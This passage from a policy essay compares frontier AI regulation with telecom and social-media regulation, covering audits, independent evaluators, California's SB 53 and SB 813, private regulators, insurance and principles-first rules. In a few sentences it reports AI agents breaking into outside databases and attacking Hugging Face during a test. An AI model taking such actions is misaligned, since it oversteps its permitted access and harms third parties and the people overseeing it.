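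Outside audits are the obvious remedy. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 have promised to commission them. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further and agreed to place independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are already disputes over what these evaluators can publish, and that developers have limited what evaluators see and given them very little time.

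Kalkar and colleagues would let the evaluator decide what information it needs, have a public body check that the request is proportionate, and have an arbitrator make the final decision if the company objects. The evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. This option matters most because a developer that hid the missing filter could no longer receive a clean report.

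Staff are at the company every day, while auditors only visit. SB 53 protects some employees who speak up, but it doesn't require any particular person to report a broken promise, as Braithwaite's compliance directors would have had to. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a similar argument for internal auditors at AI companies: pausing is so expensive that developers have a strong incentive to comply only superficially. Giving a named person a legal duty to report would be a small addition to any of these laws.

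### Where the comparison with phones and social media fails

Bad phone contracts and abusive messages happen every day, and the victims can complain about them. A regulator can therefore watch complaints rise or fall after it changes a rule. The worst AI harms may give no such signal. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, the chance of ten years without one would be:

0.99^10 = about 90%

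If the risk of a catastrophe were 0.1% a year, the chance of ten years without one would be about 99%. Ten quiet years would be very weak evidence of how large the risk had been, or of whether the frameworks had reduced it. Falling complaints were weak evidence that Australia's codes worked, but AI regulators may not have even that.

Regulators can learn some of what they need from near misses, but only if they hear about them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that once-hypothetical risks are now documented, including models that found unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases. SB 53's reporting rule did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. The law sets a 24-hour reporting deadline when death or serious injury is imminent, according to FPF's *California’s SB 53*, but near misses need reporting too. The law's author,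 Scott Wiener, now thinks California should have kept the original, broader bill, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

The enforcement pyramid is harder to transfer to AI, because starting with persuasion assumes that the first offence won't be catastrophic. That assumption is reasonable for a missed test or a late report, but not for releasing a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The pyramid can still work if the law treats a missing safeguard as the offence, whether or not anyone was harmed, because regulators can find and punish missing safeguards before a disaster.

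*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests an even earlier check. Developers might first have to notify a regulator of large training runs, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually get approval before they start, as with rocket launches. But nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, whereas engineers can work out roughly where a failed rocket would land. Approval after testing would rest on better evidence. It would have to cover internal use as well as public release, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

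AI also differs in ways that make regulation easier. An AI regulator would supervise about a dozen large, well-known developers instead of over a thousand phone companies, so it could audit each one every year. It would also have less reason to worry that small companies couldn't afford to comply with its rules.

xAI's one-week-old promise is awkward for the argument that companies follow rules they wrote themselves, though it came before SB 53 made such promises enforceable.

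The knowledge gap is wider in AI. eSafety could ask storage services for an established technique, but an AI regulator would often have to judge safeguards that only the developer has tested. Kalkar and colleagues warn that qualified evaluators are few and share friends, employers and ways of thinking with the companies' staff. One of the Carnegie report's writers, for example, has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

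### Licensed private regulators

Governments that lack expertise could license private bodies that have it. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments set the goals and competing private regulators work out how to meet them. Every developer would have to choose a regulator but could switch.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would make the system voluntary. A developer that earned a certificate would get a safe harbour from lawsuits over other people's misuse of its model, but the private body could withdraw this protection if the developer broke the rules. In the example, if hackers used the unfiltered model in April and the private body withdrew the certificate in May, the victims could sue only if the withdrawal was backdated to 1 March.

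California has adopted a cautious version. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme for recognising independent verification organisations from 1 January, according to the California State Senate. Developers don't have to hire one. Connecticut is testing a scheme in which companies that pass can use the result as evidence in civil cases, a much smaller benefit than a safe harbour.

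The best evidence against private regulators comes from the American children's privacy programmes. Few companies joined, and the members paid the people who were supposed to discipline them. A developer that could switch regulators would have even more power over its regulator. Hadfield and Clark answer that private regulators would compete on cost and convenience but not on safety, because the government would fix the required results. That could work for self-driving cars, where someone can count the crashes. For catastrophic risks, there may be nothing to count until a catastrophe has happened.

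Better rules could fix some of this. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate the people who pay for evaluations from the people who carry them out. A federal bill introduced in July 2026 would require assessments of the largest developers every six months, so the careless ones could not opt out. If an authority also assigned the evaluators, developers could not choose lenient ones.

Insurers have a stronger motive than auditors because they lose money when something goes wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that compulsory insurance could push developers into policing one another, much as American nuclear operators do through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The developers would jointly own an insurer that set the safety rules, with government approval to protect them from competition law. The nuclear operators set up their institute only after the Three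 Mile Island accident in 1979. Insurance also gives only a weak incentive to prevent the worst outcomes, since an insurer can't lose more money than it has. It would work better for frequent, moderate harms such as cyberattacks.

### Broad principles first, specific rules later

The other main proposal is to start with broad principles and move to specific rules. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that governments first require developers to follow principles such as reducing risks to an acceptable level. Regulators would watch closely how companies did this, perhaps from permanent desks in their offices, and quickly build their own expertise. Rules would replace many of the principles as good practice emerged. The approach rests on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be better if those assumptions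 are wrong.

Some of the assumptions look sound. Developers do face incentives that conflict with the public interest, and companies this large can cope with legal uncertainty. The record is mixed on the assumption that regulators are better at judging a company's safety measures than at writing detailed rules. eSafety did both competently, while ACMA needed more than two years to reject a draft it already doubted. Schuett and colleagues are unsure what the conflict of interest implies. Companies that can't be trusted with a broad principle may need detailed rules, but they may also follow those rules only superficially.

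Broad wording is also hard to enforce. A principle such as "acceptable risk" could turn every case into a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, which no authority has publicly settled.

*Trust but Verify* defends an approach similar to the principles-first one. It says governments may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence that later rules will need. This is a good argument for requiring developers to publish a great deal, but the evidence will be poor if nobody checks it. The Carnegie report itself says California needs stronger outside assessment and better information about serious incidents. Schuett and colleagues had recommended combining principles with close oversight, and California adopted the flexible principles first.

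Rules deferred until later can also take a long time to arrive. Australia's telecommunications codes began in the late 1990s, and ACMA decided to replace the main one in 2026. A legislature could write the original law to require the authority, by a set date, to turn each principle into a rule or publish its reasons for waiting.

Schuett and colleagues say that governments can already specify what information developers must report. Governments could also make part of the release promise in the example a legal requirement now. A law can require a developer to have the filter it promised, and to let someone else check that it works, before releasing the model, even if nobody knows yet what the best filter looks like.
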